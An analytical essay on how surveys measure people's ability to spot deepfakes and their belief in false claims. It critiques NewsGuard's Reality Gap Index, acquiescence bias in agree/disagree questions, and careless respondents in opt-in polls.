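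Younger people and people who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd. Among those who saw only real clips, the gap between younger and older viewers was 21 percentage points. Including the deepfake made no clear difference to either group's tendency to report more. These groups were more suspicious, but there was no sign that they were better at spotting fakes. In a survey that showed only fakes, their suspicion would have looked like skill.

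The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and asked them to select any they thought were fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else. Someone picking one clip at random would be right 20% of the time, so the warning seems to have helped very little.

That comparison is unfair to the respondents, because 45% of them selected more than one clip and so could not count as correct. Among the 55% who selected just one, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. If everyone had guessed but selected one or several clips in the same proportions, only 11% would have picked the deepfake alone. In fact 21.6% did, which is still low but shows some ability. Lewis and colleagues point out that a person who is right about each video 65% of the time would classify five in a row correctly only 11.6% of the time, and the same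 arithmetic inflates the failure rate in the Which? test.

The remaining 78.4% said at least one genuine clip was fake. Lewis and colleagues suggest that warnings may make people more sceptical of everything they see. That is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. The phrase "at least one" invited people to select several clips, and the warned group answered a different question from the unwarned groups. To measure the warning's effect, the researchers would have needed to ask everyone the same question and warn some people who saw only real clips.

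### Tests and everyday viewing

Other evidence suggests that people watch differently when they are looking for fakes. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people. The participants first watched 20 videos to describe them, then another 20 to decide which were AI-made. With the AI-made videos, their eyes moved further and rested for less time on each point in the second task than in the first.

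One of those videos showed a balloon bursting while a stick in the background turned into two. People who were just watching mostly looked at the balloon, while people checking for AI paid more attention to the stick. Participants were right 66.4% of the time when checking for AI, and they might have done worse when just watching. Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change in attention.

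In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) told 391 participants that exactly half of 20 videos were deepfakes, and gave some of them a list of detection tips. The tips made people pay more attention to skin and facial movements but did not improve their accuracy, which averaged 61% across all participants. The study used older videos, and many participants were students.

Being alert to fakes can also make people doubt genuine footage. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, participants who first watched videos with clear AI labels reported more doubt about the genuine videos that followed than participants who had seen only genuine ones. A test that mixes real and fake clips may have the same effect from one clip to the next. Some false alarms happen even without such prompting. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, some viewers of an unaltered video said it had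 been digitally altered.

Tests also contain a far higher share of fakes than most people are likely to see in daily life. When fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct accusations, just as false positives can outnumber real believers in a survey about a rare belief. At the rates Xue and colleagues found, 63% of accusations are right when half the videos are fake, but only 8% are right when one video in 20 is fake. People are probably less suspicious outside a test, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more fakes. Accuracy in an announced test is therefore likely to overstate how many fakes people catch in daily life.

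However, most tests remove information that people could normally use. Several of the studies above used silent clips, some only five seconds long. Which? recognised the Boots deepfake mainly because it had not come from the company's verified account. A respondent who saw only the video would not have had that clue. Outside a test, a cautious viewer can look at the account, read the comments, search for other reports or ask a friend.

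*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where users discuss whether content is real. It notes that most earlier research tested people alone with fixed material. Discussion may help when one person spots a flaw and shows it to others. Adding up votes helps less. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos and found that combining them couldn't reveal manipulations that most people had missed.

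The context around a video can also mislead people. Which? warns that fraudsters get verification badges to make their accounts look genuine, and many people never check an account. Telling participants that some videos are fake probably makes a test overstate how well people spot fakes, while removing the context probably makes it understate this. Nobody has measured both effects for the same videos, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

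A more realistic test would put a few scam adverts into an imitation social media feed, with account names and comments, and tell participants about the fakes only afterwards. Researchers could randomly vary whether people received a warning and whether they could see the account that posted the advert. They could also record who tried to follow the link, since a viewer who thinks an advert is real but ignores it loses no money.

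## NewsGuard's index of people who believe one of three false claims

The Which? test measured whether people recognise fakes. Campaigners also want to know whether the public believes the false stories that fakes help to spread. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, measures this with a regular survey called the Reality Gap Index. The polling firm YouGov shows 1,000 American adults three false claims circulating online and asks them to mark each one "true", "false" or "not sure". The index is the share who mark at least one claim "true".

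NewsGuard (2025) launched the index to track how well hoaxes, including AI-generated fakes and Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, mislead the American public. NewsGuard's analysts choose three false claims for each survey from a database they keep, judging how widely each has spread and how much harm it could do. Respondents see a correction of every claim at the end of the survey.

The index was 49% in June 2025 and peaked at 64% in July. It averaged 46% over the seven surveys from June to December, according to a NewsGuard summary reposted in beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims Across Seven Months*. NewsGuard has since switched from monthly to quarterly surveys, and its *Reality Gap Index*, the page that describes the method, gives no results for 2026. Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure if attempts on Trump's* (2026) covers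 a separate NewsGuard poll from spring 2026, which used the same three answer options as the index to ask whether attacks on Donald Trump were staged.

Most of the index is not specifically about AI. NewsGuard's reports on the June and July results attribute none of the six claims to AI-generated material. One of the August claims did depend on it: 35% of respondents believed that AI-made photos and videos that appeared to show Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls were authentic. The annual summary mentions other questions about pictures and videos but groups AI-generated ones with real ones taken out of context. The 46% average is therefore not an estimate of belief in AI-generated fakes.

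### How three answers become one percentage

NewsGuard published these results for June:

| Claim | True | Not sure | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US senators spent $800,000 of public money on hotels during a trip to Ukraine | 27% | 57% | 17% |
| Somebody planted pallets of bricks in Los Angeles to arm protesters | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| White South Africans are the victims of a "white genocide" | 26% | 33% | 40% |

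On average, about 26% of respondents endorsed each claim, yet the index was 49%, because it counts anyone who endorsed any of them. How far the index rises above the separate percentages depends on how much the three groups of believers overlap. With as much overlap as possible, it would have been 27%. If nobody had endorsed more than one claim, it would have been 77%. If each person's three answers had been unrelated to one another, it would have been:

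1 − (0.73 × 0.76 × 0.74) = 59%

The real figure was lower, so people who endorsed one claim were more likely than others to endorse another.

Out of every 100 respondents, 49 gave a total of 77 "true" answers, or about 1.6 each. So between 21 and 35 of those 49 endorsed only one claim and marked the other two "false" or "not sure". The index counts them the same as someone who believed all three.

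A person who chose at random among "true," "false" and "not sure" would have a 70% chance (19 in 27) of answering "true" at least once and so counting as a believer. They would have a 3.7% chance (1 in 27) of marking all three claims false. In July, NewsGuard reported that 3.6% of Americans had marked all three false. The respondents clearly weren't choosing at random, since they chose "not sure" much more often for some claims than for others. But almost anyone who is unsure about some of the news will fail to mark all three false, so the 3.6% is poor evidence that the public is badly misinformed.

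The share of people who believe at least one false claim tends to rise as a survey includes more claims. In April 2025, before the index began, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about ten false claims for NewsGuard. beSpacific's *One Third of Americans Believe Russian Disinformation* reports that 78% believed at least one of the ten, and 34% believed at least one of the three that Russian state media had started or mainly spread. The number of claims could explain the whole difference, even if the other seven were no more convincing. If 14% of people believed each claim, and their answers to different claims were unrelated, 36% would believe at least one of three and 78% at least one of ten.

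### Why the index rises and falls

The index rose by 15 points between June and July, too much to be explained by chance in choosing respondents. According to the full headline of NewsGuard's *July's Reality Gap Index Hits 64*, propagandists and hoaxers had fooled Americans "64% of the time". That would be right if 64% of the answers had been "true", but only about 30% were. Of the respondents, 37.5% believed that cuts by the Trump administration had stopped the National Weather Service from issuing timely alerts about floods in Texas, 36.5% that an alligator-infested moat surrounded a migrant detention centre in Florida, and 14.7% that the man suspected of shooting Minnesota lawmakers was a Democrat.

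Average endorsement was therefore only four points higher than in June. If the groups answering "true" to each claim had overlapped as much in July as in June, the index would have risen to about 56%. Half of the increase came from higher endorsement and the rest from the smaller overlap.

Politics may well be the reason. June's claims all seem likely to have appealed more to conservatives, so the same people could easily have believed several of them. In July, one claim blamed the Trump administration for a disaster and another linked a Democrat to a shooting, and few people would have been inclined to believe both. A survey with claims that appeal to different sides will tend to produce a higher index than one whose claims all appeal to the same side, even if the public is equally gullible both times.

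The index later fell even more sharply. NewsGuard gives an average of 50% for the first six surveys and 46% for all seven, so the December figure must have been about 22% (roughly 16% to 28%, allowing for rounding). Americans surely did not become that much harder to fool within a few months. NewsGuard warns that such changes may have less to do with gullibility than with the spread and appeal of the claims. The warning is sensible, but it also means that the index can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse, which is the main purpose of a regular index.

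Endorsement did not rise with views either. In July, the claim about the Minnesota suspect had by far the most views on the social media platform X, about 96 million, but the lowest endorsement. The weather claim had about 16 million views and the highest endorsement. Three claims are too few to establish a pattern, but these results would make sense if people mostly endorse what seems plausible to them, whether or not they have come across it before. The detention centre in Florida is called "Alligator Alcatraz", so a respondent who knows only the name could reasonably expect alligators around the building and easily miss the false detail, the moat.

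Another problem with the weather question is that it combines two claims, that the alerts were late and that the cuts were to blame. Somebody who disapproved of the cuts but had no idea when the alerts went out might still have marked the whole statement "true".

The survey's strengths are that it uses claims people could have encountered that month and asks about them the same way each time. NewsGuard has also published results for individual claims, which are more informative than the index. The survey lets people answer "not sure", which an average of 44% chose in June. If it had forced those people to pick "true" or "false" and they had split evenly, average endorsement would have been 48% instead of 26%.

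NewsGuard sometimes loses this advantage when it reports the results. It stressed that 73% of Americans either believed the Trump–Epstein pictures were real (35%) or were unsure (38%). But "not sure" is a reasonable answer from somebody who has never seen the pictures, and it shouldn't count as evidence that they were misled.

### True and invented claims for comparison

Every claim in the survey is false, so a respondent can get a perfect result by marking everything "false", without knowing anything about the news. A deepfake test that contains no real videos has the same weakness.

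NewsGuard could measure how well people tell true stories from false ones by adding true stories about as prominent and surprising as the false ones. Suppose 26% of respondents endorse the average false claim. If 70% endorse the average true one, the public can tell them apart fairly well. If only 30% do, people can barely tell them apart, and the 26% mostly reflects how readily they call any news story true. Researchers can also estimate that readiness by reversing the wording of some claims.

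Placebo claims, unlike true stories, can help show how many people had met a false claim before the survey. The best-known example is *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017), which surveyed 1,208 American adults shortly after the election. Respondents saw false headlines that had circulated during the campaign and others invented for the study, and were asked whether they remembered seeing each one and had believed it. On average, about 15% remembered seeing a false headline that had circulated, and about 8% said they had seen and believed it. For the invented headlines, the figures were about 14% and 8%.

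The invented headlines scored almost as high as the false ones that had circulated, so we can't assume that the campaign's false stories had reached and convinced most of the 8%. The stories may still have convinced some people, because an invented headline may be more plausible than one that circulated, and some respondents may have confused it with something similar they had read. A placebo claim is only a good comparison if it resembles the real claims in subject, tone and plausibility.

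NewsGuard doesn't test placebo claims, and doing so could change how readers interpret its index. Suppose a June survey had used three invented claims, such as one about two other senators and a different hotel bill. If 20% of respondents had endorsed each claim and their answers were unrelated, the index would have been 49%, the same as the real June figure, even though no propagandist had spread any of the claims. The actual rate might be much lower, particularly with a "not sure" option, but nobody can know without asking respondents about invented claims. NewsGuard already corrects its claims at the end of the survey, so it could correct the invented ones too, which would address the objection that placebo claims put new falsehoods into people's heads.

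### How firmly people hold a false belief

People who have no idea can answer "not sure", but "true" covers everything from a hunch to a conviction. *Poll* (2023), by the American health research organisation KFF, shows how much this can matter. At least four in ten adults had heard each of ten false claims about COVID-19, reproductive health and gun violence. The share who called a claim "definitely true" ranged from 3% to 18%. KFF concluded that a significant part of the public holds tentative beliefs that lean one way or the other. Anyone in that group who leans towards a falsehood might well answer "true" in NewsGuard's survey.

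Even people who say they are certain may not be. Graham tested this by interviewing the same people twice, usually weeks or months apart, because a firm belief should last. In most of the surveys, respondents chose between two answers and said how likely theirs was to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Graham then calculated how much they believed their *first* answer at the second interview. Someone who gave the same answer with 90% certainty scored 90%, while someone who switched answers with 90% certainty scored 10%.

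In a first interview, one Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that the controversy would have ended if he had. In the second, the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it. A survey with only the first interview would have recorded a fairly confident false belief.

The political questions went to 886 people, some of whom waited five months for the second interview and others a year. Another 2,999 people answered questions about science and COVID-19. The table shows averages for the disputed topics in each group:

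| First answer | Certainty at first | Belief in that answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, correct | 85% | 79% |
| Politics, wrong | 74% | 55% |
| Science and COVID-19, correct and fully certain | 100% | 93% |
| Science and COVID-19, wrong and fully certain | 100% | 77% |

People who had given a wrong answer about politics were, on average, close to 50–50 in their belief by the second interview. Those who had given the correct answer had hardly moved, so the certainty scale can't be the whole problem. A separate survey asked 1,749 people which of four programmes the US government spends least on. One to three weeks later, about half of those who had been wrong gave the same wrong answer again, regardless of how certain they had been.

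Some people may have learned the truth between interviews, which would weaken belief in wrong answers but not in correct ones. To guard against this, Graham also measured belief within a single survey, by letting respondents choose between winning a prize if their answer was right and having a fixed chance of winning the same prize. On the science and COVID-19 questions, this method gave similar results to the repeated interviews.

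Graham also asked about falsehoods that nobody campaigns for, such as the claims that electrons are larger than atoms and that lasers work by focusing sound waves. People who were certain of these held on to them at least as firmly as others did to the claim that vaccines cause autism. So a survey can find confident wrong answers where there has been no hoax, although NewsGuard presents its index as a measure of how well hoaxers persuade people.

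Some false beliefs were much firmer than others. At the second interview, people who had been certain that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, still gave that answer a probability of 86%, while those who had been certain that the planet had not warmed had, on average, no real confidence in that answer. These differences are a good reason not to combine three very different claims into one index.

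Despite these results, wrong answers may still be meaningful. Someone whose confidence drops from 100% to 77% still thinks the falsehood is probably true, and might vote or make medical decisions on that basis. The 77% average may also combine people with different levels of belief. For example, if everyone who had claimed certainty was now at either 100% or 50%, just over half would still believe the falsehood completely.

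Graham notes that a "don't know" option is good at removing blind guesses, but some people who still choose an answer aren't firm believers. The 26% who endorsed the average June claim therefore probably include few people who guessed blindly and many who inferred their answer. NewsGuard could check this by interviewing the same people again a month later. It could also add a certainty scale, preferably after a short exercise Graham designed to teach people how to use one. The exercise takes 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40% more stable, so people who said they were certain were more likely to be certain.

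### From a false claim to the fake that carried it

Someone can firmly believe a false claim without having seen the fake that spread it. This could happen even with the August question about Trump and Epstein, which was about AI-made pictures themselves. Malay Mail (2025) reported that NewsGuard had used several detection tools to establish that the material was AI-generated, and that no authentic photographs of the two men with underage girls appear to exist. But Trump and Epstein were friends until they fell out in 2004, and many genuine photographs show them together at parties. A respondent who knew this and had never seen the fakes might guess that the pictures in the question were real.

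NewsGuard's method also relies on written statements. As far as its description of the method shows, respondents judged written accounts of the pictures without seeing them. Seeing the pictures might have let some respondents spot the fakes immediately but made others more likely to believe them.

The fakes might account for only a small part of the 35%, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 respondents had seen the fakes, and 45% of them thought they were real, compared with 32.5% of the other 800. Then 350 people, or 35%, would say they were real. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the fakes would have changed the answers of only 25 people, or 2.5% of the sample, and the other 325 would have given the same answer without seeing them.

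NewsGuard could ask respondents whether they had seen the pictures, but those who had would probably differ from those who hadn't. People who dislike Trump are more likely both to follow accounts that share such pictures and to believe them, so a simple comparison would tend to exaggerate the effect of the fakes. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose at random who sees a fake.

The index could also miss a real effect of the fakes. Someone who already suspected that such pictures existed, and became certain after seeing the fakes, would answer "true" whether or not they had seen them.

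## Experiments that reverse the wording of false claims

In NewsGuard's survey, answering "true" always counts as believing a false claim, so people who tend to agree with statements regardless of their content will be counted as misinformed. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, the political scientists Hill and Roberts (2022) measured the effect of this tendency, called acquiescence bias. They gave some respondents a claim, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and gave others its denial. A computer randomly chose the version for each person and each question.

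If nobody tended to agree regardless of what a statement said, the share of people who accept the claim would match the share who reject the denial, apart from chance. If more people accept the claim than reject the denial, some of them are probably agreeing with whatever they read.

Hill and Roberts tried this with 53 questions in six surveys of about 8,000 people in total in the United States and China between 2016 and 2021. The topics ranged from conspiracy theories to economic statistics. The gap was in the expected direction on all but one question, which was about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reversed version of that question stated that American officials had tried to prevent the attacks and had not wanted a war, so people could reject it without thinking that the government had planned the attacks.

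The table shows some of the larger gaps from the American survey of December 2020. Answers of "not sure" are counted as not endorsing the claim, and the midpoint is halfway between the two percentages.

| Statement | Accept it | Reject its opposite | Midpoint | Excess over midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New emails changed the FBI director's view that Hillary Clinton should face no charges (false) | 44% | 11% | 27.5% | 60% |
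| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails (true) | 64% | 22% | 43% | 49% |
| Trump refused to say whether he would concede if he lost in 2016 (true) | 53% | 32% | 42.5% | 25% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly (opinion) | 24% | 12% | 18% | 33% |

Hill and Roberts summarise that the bias inflates estimates by up to 50%, but by this measure it can be larger. It affects true statements as well as false ones. Its size varies a lot. For example, the original and reversed wordings of the claim that China created the coronavirus as a weapon gave similar results.

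The bias can also distort comparisons between groups, because it was larger among younger people and those who called themselves very conservative or very liberal. For the most widely reported fake stories of the 2016 election, the link between a person's ideology and belief in stories that suited it was 45% weaker when respondents saw the denials. A poll that uses only the claims could therefore exaggerate how much one side believes fakes about the other.

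### Correcting a figure for a fake video

Suppose a pollster shows an AI-made video to 1,000 people. Half of them judge the statement "the video is real", and 35% accept it. The other half judge "the video is not real", and 22% reject it. Hill and Roberts assume that the bias raises the first figure by as much as it lowers the second:

share accepting the claim = belief + bias

share rejecting the denial = belief − bias

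Belief is therefore the midpoint, (35 + 22) ÷ 2 = 28.5%, and the bias is half the gap, (35 − 22) ÷ 2 = 6.5 percentage points. A pollster who had used only the statement "the video is real" would have overstated belief by almost a quarter.

Even with the sample split, the midpoint estimate has a margin of error of about three points either way, much the same as if all 1,000 people had judged a single statement. The margin for the gap is larger, about 5.5 points, so a survey of this size could easily miss a five-point gap on one question.

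The method's weak point is its assumption that the bias is equal in both directions, which Hill and Roberts say is untested. Suppose the whole gap comes from 13% of the sample who click "true" without thinking. Then the 22% who rejected the denial do believe the video, because they didn't just click "true." What the 13% believe is unknown, and the midpoint is correct only if half of them would have thought the video was real. If they were fooled at the same rate as everyone else, about a quarter would have, and the true figure would be 25%.

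This matters more for outlandish fakes that few people believe. If 15% accept the claim and 2% reject its denial, the corrected figure is the midpoint, 8.5%. But only about 2.3% of the people who answered sincerely believe the claim, so the corrected figure could be nearly four times too high.

The midpoint could also be too low. People who believe the claim have to reject a denial by saying it is false that something did not happen, and some will be confused by the double negative. Hill raised a similar possibility in an interview, *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think* (2022). The average bias was slightly larger on the 35 questions where the second version only added or removed "not", which would fit this explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Hill and Roberts recommend publishing the results for both wordings as well as the combined figure.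 Readers of the video poll would then know that the result ranges from 22% to 35% depending on the wording.

### The mistake about education

In the original article, less educated people seemed more prone to the bias, as earlier research going back to 1960 had found. But 14 of the 2,055 people in the December 2020 survey had a recorded education level of −3105, the survey company's code for "none of the above" on a question with eight categories. The analysis treated this code as a real number, so these 14 people counted as thousands of steps less educated than anyone else and had an enormous influence on the result.

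Three other political scientists spotted the error. Without the 14 people, the link reversed, and the most educated respondents appeared the most likely to agree with any statement. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction in January under the article's original title. They stood by their main findings, since the error didn't affect the overall gap between the two wordings. They called the new link with education surprising, said it deserved more study, and admitted that they should have noticed how tiny the original education estimates were.

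Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), who had found the error, suspected that some of the supposed postgraduates had lied about their education and clicked through the questions for the reward. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports how they repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two panels, adding eight questions about the 2024 election. One panel was the original platform, Lucid, which now belongs to Cint. The other was Bovitz, a higher-quality panel whose records let the researchers check what people said about their education.

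| Survey | Respondents | Gap between wordings | Change in gap per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020 (corrected) | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | no clear change |

The first row has only 1,400 people because Hill and Roberts left out those who didn't identify with a party. These estimates are for the whole gap. Under Hill and Roberts's assumption, a one-sided question would overstate belief by half the gap, or about seven points in the original survey, six on Lucid/Cint and two and a half on Bovitz. For comparison, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate of around 10% by the psychologist Jon Krosnick.

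One of the new questions was about the false rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Some respondents read that the city manager had confirmed receiving credible reports of this, and others read that he had denied it. On Bovitz, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. Agreement with the false version was lower among postgraduates (25%) than among people with a high school education or less (roughly 35%). On Lucid/Cint, the wording made a difference of nearly 25 points among people who said they were postgraduates, and no clear difference among anyone else.

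Cruz and colleagues also considered two innocent explanations for the link with education, but their tests supported neither. The first was that educated people half-remember a controversy and defer to the researchers on the details. In that case, the effect should have been weaker for recent, famous stories such as the Springfield one, and people who knew more about politics should have agreed more, but the data showed neither pattern. The second was that educated people are less willing to admit that they are unsure. Removing the "not sure" option for some respondents, chosen at random, showed that this didn't explain the link. Fraud and carelessness are the best explanation, although the two panels may differ in other ways.

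Attention checks did not fix the problems with the weaker panel, Lucid/Cint. About 41% of its respondents passed all the checks, compared with 66% on Bovitz. Among the Lucid/Cint respondents who passed, the suspicious link with education was weaker but remained. The published estimates imply a gap of roughly nine points for a person of average education in this group, compared with about five in the equivalent Bovitz group. In 2020, Hill and Roberts also excluded people who failed an attention check, and still found the largest gap of the three surveys.

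If a poll found that postgraduates were unusually likely to believe a deepfake, the result might therefore only reflect respondents who lied about having a degree. The estimate of total belief would be less distorted. In NewsGuard's June survey, an average of 26% of respondents endorsed each claim. If its questions had the same average gap as those on Bovitz, the corrected figure would be about 24%. With the gap from the original Lucid survey, it would be about 19%.

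A better panel doesn't always make the bias small, though. In a survey that began in December 2017, Hill and Roberts used the nationally representative panel of NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that the Trump administration had proposed cutting food stamps by *more* than $60 billion, and others how likely it was that the proposed cut was *less* than that. The two average answers should have added up to about 100%, but they came to 146%, even though respondents could earn small bonuses for accuracy. On Lucid, three years later, the total for the same question was 132%.

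Few people know the size of a proposed budget cut, so most respondents had little besides the statement itself to judge by. Viewers of an unfamiliar video are often in the same position. Cruz and colleagues averaged across 20 statements, many of them about famous events, so their estimate of 4.9 points may be too low for questions about obscure fakes.

### Why "is this AI-made?" lowers the figure

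Acquiescence bias pushes people towards answering "yes", so its effect on the estimate depends on how the question is worded. Asking "is this video real?" about a fake overstates belief, because people who say "yes" without thinking count as fooled. Asking "is this video AI-made?" understates belief, because the same people count as having spotted the fake.

In the invented poll above, a campaigner for stricter rules could truthfully report that 35% of people thought the fake was real. A social media company could use the other wording and report 22%, assuming that people treat "AI-made" and "not real" as the same thing. Separately, mentioning AI may make people more suspicious, which would lower the second figure further.

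The wording matters for genuine videos too. Take a group of viewers who call 69% of fakes and 31% of real videos fake, so that they lean neither way. Now suppose that 13% of them stop watching and answer "yes" to everything:

| Question | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this AI-made?" | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| "Is this real?" | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | +0.18 |

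The public looks suspicious under the first wording and trusting under the second. People's measured ability to tell real videos from fake ones, d′, is the same under both wordings, though it is lower than the 1.0 they would have scored if everyone had kept watching. A study that reported only the share of fakes correctly identified would show a 13-point difference unrelated to the videos.

When people judge videos, a tendency to say "yes" may compete with a tendency to trust what they see. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants identified real videos more reliably than deepfakes, and the paper links this to earlier evidence of a "realness bias", in which people assume that a video is authentic by default. A question such as "is this AI-made?" could partly hide that bias, because answering "yes" means calling the video fake. Which? largely avoided the problem by asking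 people which videos were real and which were fake, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Hill and Roberts tested written statements, so the size of the effect could be quite different for deepfakes.

### A one-sided question from 2026

Pollsters still publish one-sided questions. In Echelon Insights' *July 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2,015 American adults surveyed from 29 July to 4 August said whether they agreed that official accounts of big events are usually "a cover story" concealing the truth. The question wasn't about AI, but people who agree may find it easy to dismiss genuine footage as fake.

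In the survey, 48% agreed, 17% disagreed, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed and 8% were unsure. Echelon Insights and Foretell's *How Americans decide what's real* (2026) uses the 48% as its headline estimate and stresses that the view is common in both parties, with 53% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats agreeing. Most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat" (29% of respondents, compared with 19% who agreed strongly).

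The survey included three more statements about secret plots and hidden power alongside this one, and agreeing was the conspiratorial answer to all four. Echelon Insights randomised whether the scale started with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". This deals with people who pick the first option, but not with people who tend to agree whichever way the scale runs.

Correcting for gaps like those that Cruz and colleagues report would lower the 48% to between 41% and 46%. Gaps can be larger for broad statements of opinion. In Hill and Roberts's survey, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the reversed statement that they need not accept it. Correcting for a gap that size would lower the 48% to 34%.

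Another question in the same survey gives a rough idea of how much the direction of the wording may matter. Only 31% of respondents disagreed that most major institutions in the country are "basically trustworthy", a statement for which disagreeing is the distrustful answer. Someone can trust most institutions and still doubt official accounts of big events, so this isn't a proper reversal. Respondents also didn't agree with every statement, since 53% disagreed that most information they see on social media is accurate.

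Echelon Insights and Foretell also sorted respondents into six "tribes". One tribe, the "Dot Connectors", trusts nearly every source of information, including the federal government, yet more than nine in ten of its members think official accounts are cover stories. Some people may well hold both views, but we would also expect a group like this if some respondents gave the positive answer to every question. Echelon Insights could check for this by reversing the wording of two of the four statements in its next survey.

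### Better questions and their limits

The simplest improvement is to offer as many ways to disagree as to agree. Sutton and Douglas (2020), in *Agreeing to disagree*, criticise a British survey in which 45% of participants seemed to agree that Covid-19 was a Chinese bioweapon. Participants had four ways to agree, from "a little" to "completely", and only one way to disagree, so somebody choosing at random had an 80% chance of counting as a believer. *Coronavirus conspiracy beliefs, mistrust, and compliance* quotes similar criticism from Anthony Masters, a statistical ambassador for the Royal Statistical Society, who also objected that people with no opinion had no way to say so. A balanced scale would remove the imbalance but not people's tendency to agree, as the Echelon Insights question illustrates.

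Pollsters can measure people's tendency to agree with a statement however it is worded by randomly reversing the statement, which costs almost nothing in an online survey. Writing a true opposite is harder. "This video is AI-made" is not the opposite of "this video is real", because a video can be staged, misleadingly edited or years old without any use of AI. A viewer who thinks actors staged the scene might reject both statements. "A camera recorded these events as they happened" is more precise, but people could reject it because they suspect anything from a deepfake to a misleading cut.

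Pollsters can also put a claim and its opposite in one question and ask which is more likely to be true. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, did this in 2020. Respondents chose, for example, between statements that Russia had and had not tried to interfere in the 2016 election, then said how confident they were. This format removes the option of simply agreeing with a statement, and Cruz and colleagues prefer it in most cases.

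Asking people to choose between two statements doesn't remove all wording effects. The survey always listed the statements in the same order, so any preference for the first would have gone unnoticed. It did vary the order of the confidence options. Among people who thought Russia had interfered, 24% were "extremely" confident when that option came last and 32% when it came first. Hill and Roberts suggest randomising both orders.

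Another option is to offer several explanations of an event, only one of them false or conspiratorial. This may also keep the survey from spreading the false belief. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs* found that asking about a conspiracy theory can spread belief in it, but not when the question also offers an ordinary explanation. This matters for polls about fakes because pollsters may be describing the fake to many people for the first time.

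Hill and Roberts compared multiple-choice questions with their own corrected estimates for three conspiracy theories:

| Belief | Multiple choice | Corrected agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama's health care law set up "death panels" | 18% | 28% |
| Obama was born abroad | 33% | 26% |
| Aircraft trails are secret government chemicals | 13% | 15% |

Neither method gives consistently lower figures, and no outside record shows which is closer to the truth. The multiple-choice results also depend on the other options. For the health care question, one alternative was that the law had nationalised health care, which was also false. About a fifth of the people who had endorsed death panels in the true-or-false version chose that answer. Some of them may have picked the harshest answer available just to criticise the law.

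A pollster asking about a fake video could offer the answers "a camera recorded this", "somebody staged or misleadingly edited this", "somebody made or altered this with AI" and "not sure", with the first three in random order. Including "not sure" may not reduce the tendency to agree in true-or-false questions, since the wording mattered most among Bovitz respondents when that option was available. But when no answer involves agreeing with a claim, "not sure" gives people who have no idea an honest answer.

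## Pew's check on careless and dishonest respondents

Reversing a claim exposes people who agree with everything, but it can miss those who click at random, lie about who they are or answer as a joke. Asking a question with a known answer can help find them. In February 2022, researchers at the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which roughly 0% of Americans have. In the survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have one.

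In December 2023, *The Economist* and YouGov, which also conducts NewsGuard's surveys, published a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The result made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). A month later, Pew's researchers asked the same question in a survey of 5,140 adults from their own probability panel. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

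Pew's researchers disliked the question because it asks people to agree or disagree, the phrase "is a myth" is unclear, and on such a sensitive subject some people may answer to express a feeling rather than report a belief. But both polls used the same wording, so these faults alone can't explain the gap between them.

### How careless answers create believers

If 3% is the true figure, about 18% of the young people who did not believe the claim must have agreed with it in the opt-in poll. That would happen if 36% of the young respondents were careless and agreed half the time, or if 18% agreed with everything. Either way, only about 3 in 20 people counted as Holocaust deniers would really have been deniers.

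Carelessness may not explain all of the difference between the opt-in poll and Pew's survey. In the opt-in poll, 48% of under-30s said abortion should always be illegal or should be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. If 36% of the opt-in under-30s had been careless and chosen one of those answers half the time, and the rest had answered like Pew's respondents, the figure would have been only 33%. Careless respondents may have favoured those answers, or the young people on the two panels may have had different views.

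False answers about age make the problem worse for some groups. A later Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), suggests that people claim to be young or Hispanic to qualify for paid surveys, because researchers want such respondents. Pollsters also often ask about Hispanic origin with a yes-or-no question, so people who always answer "yes" would be counted as Hispanic.

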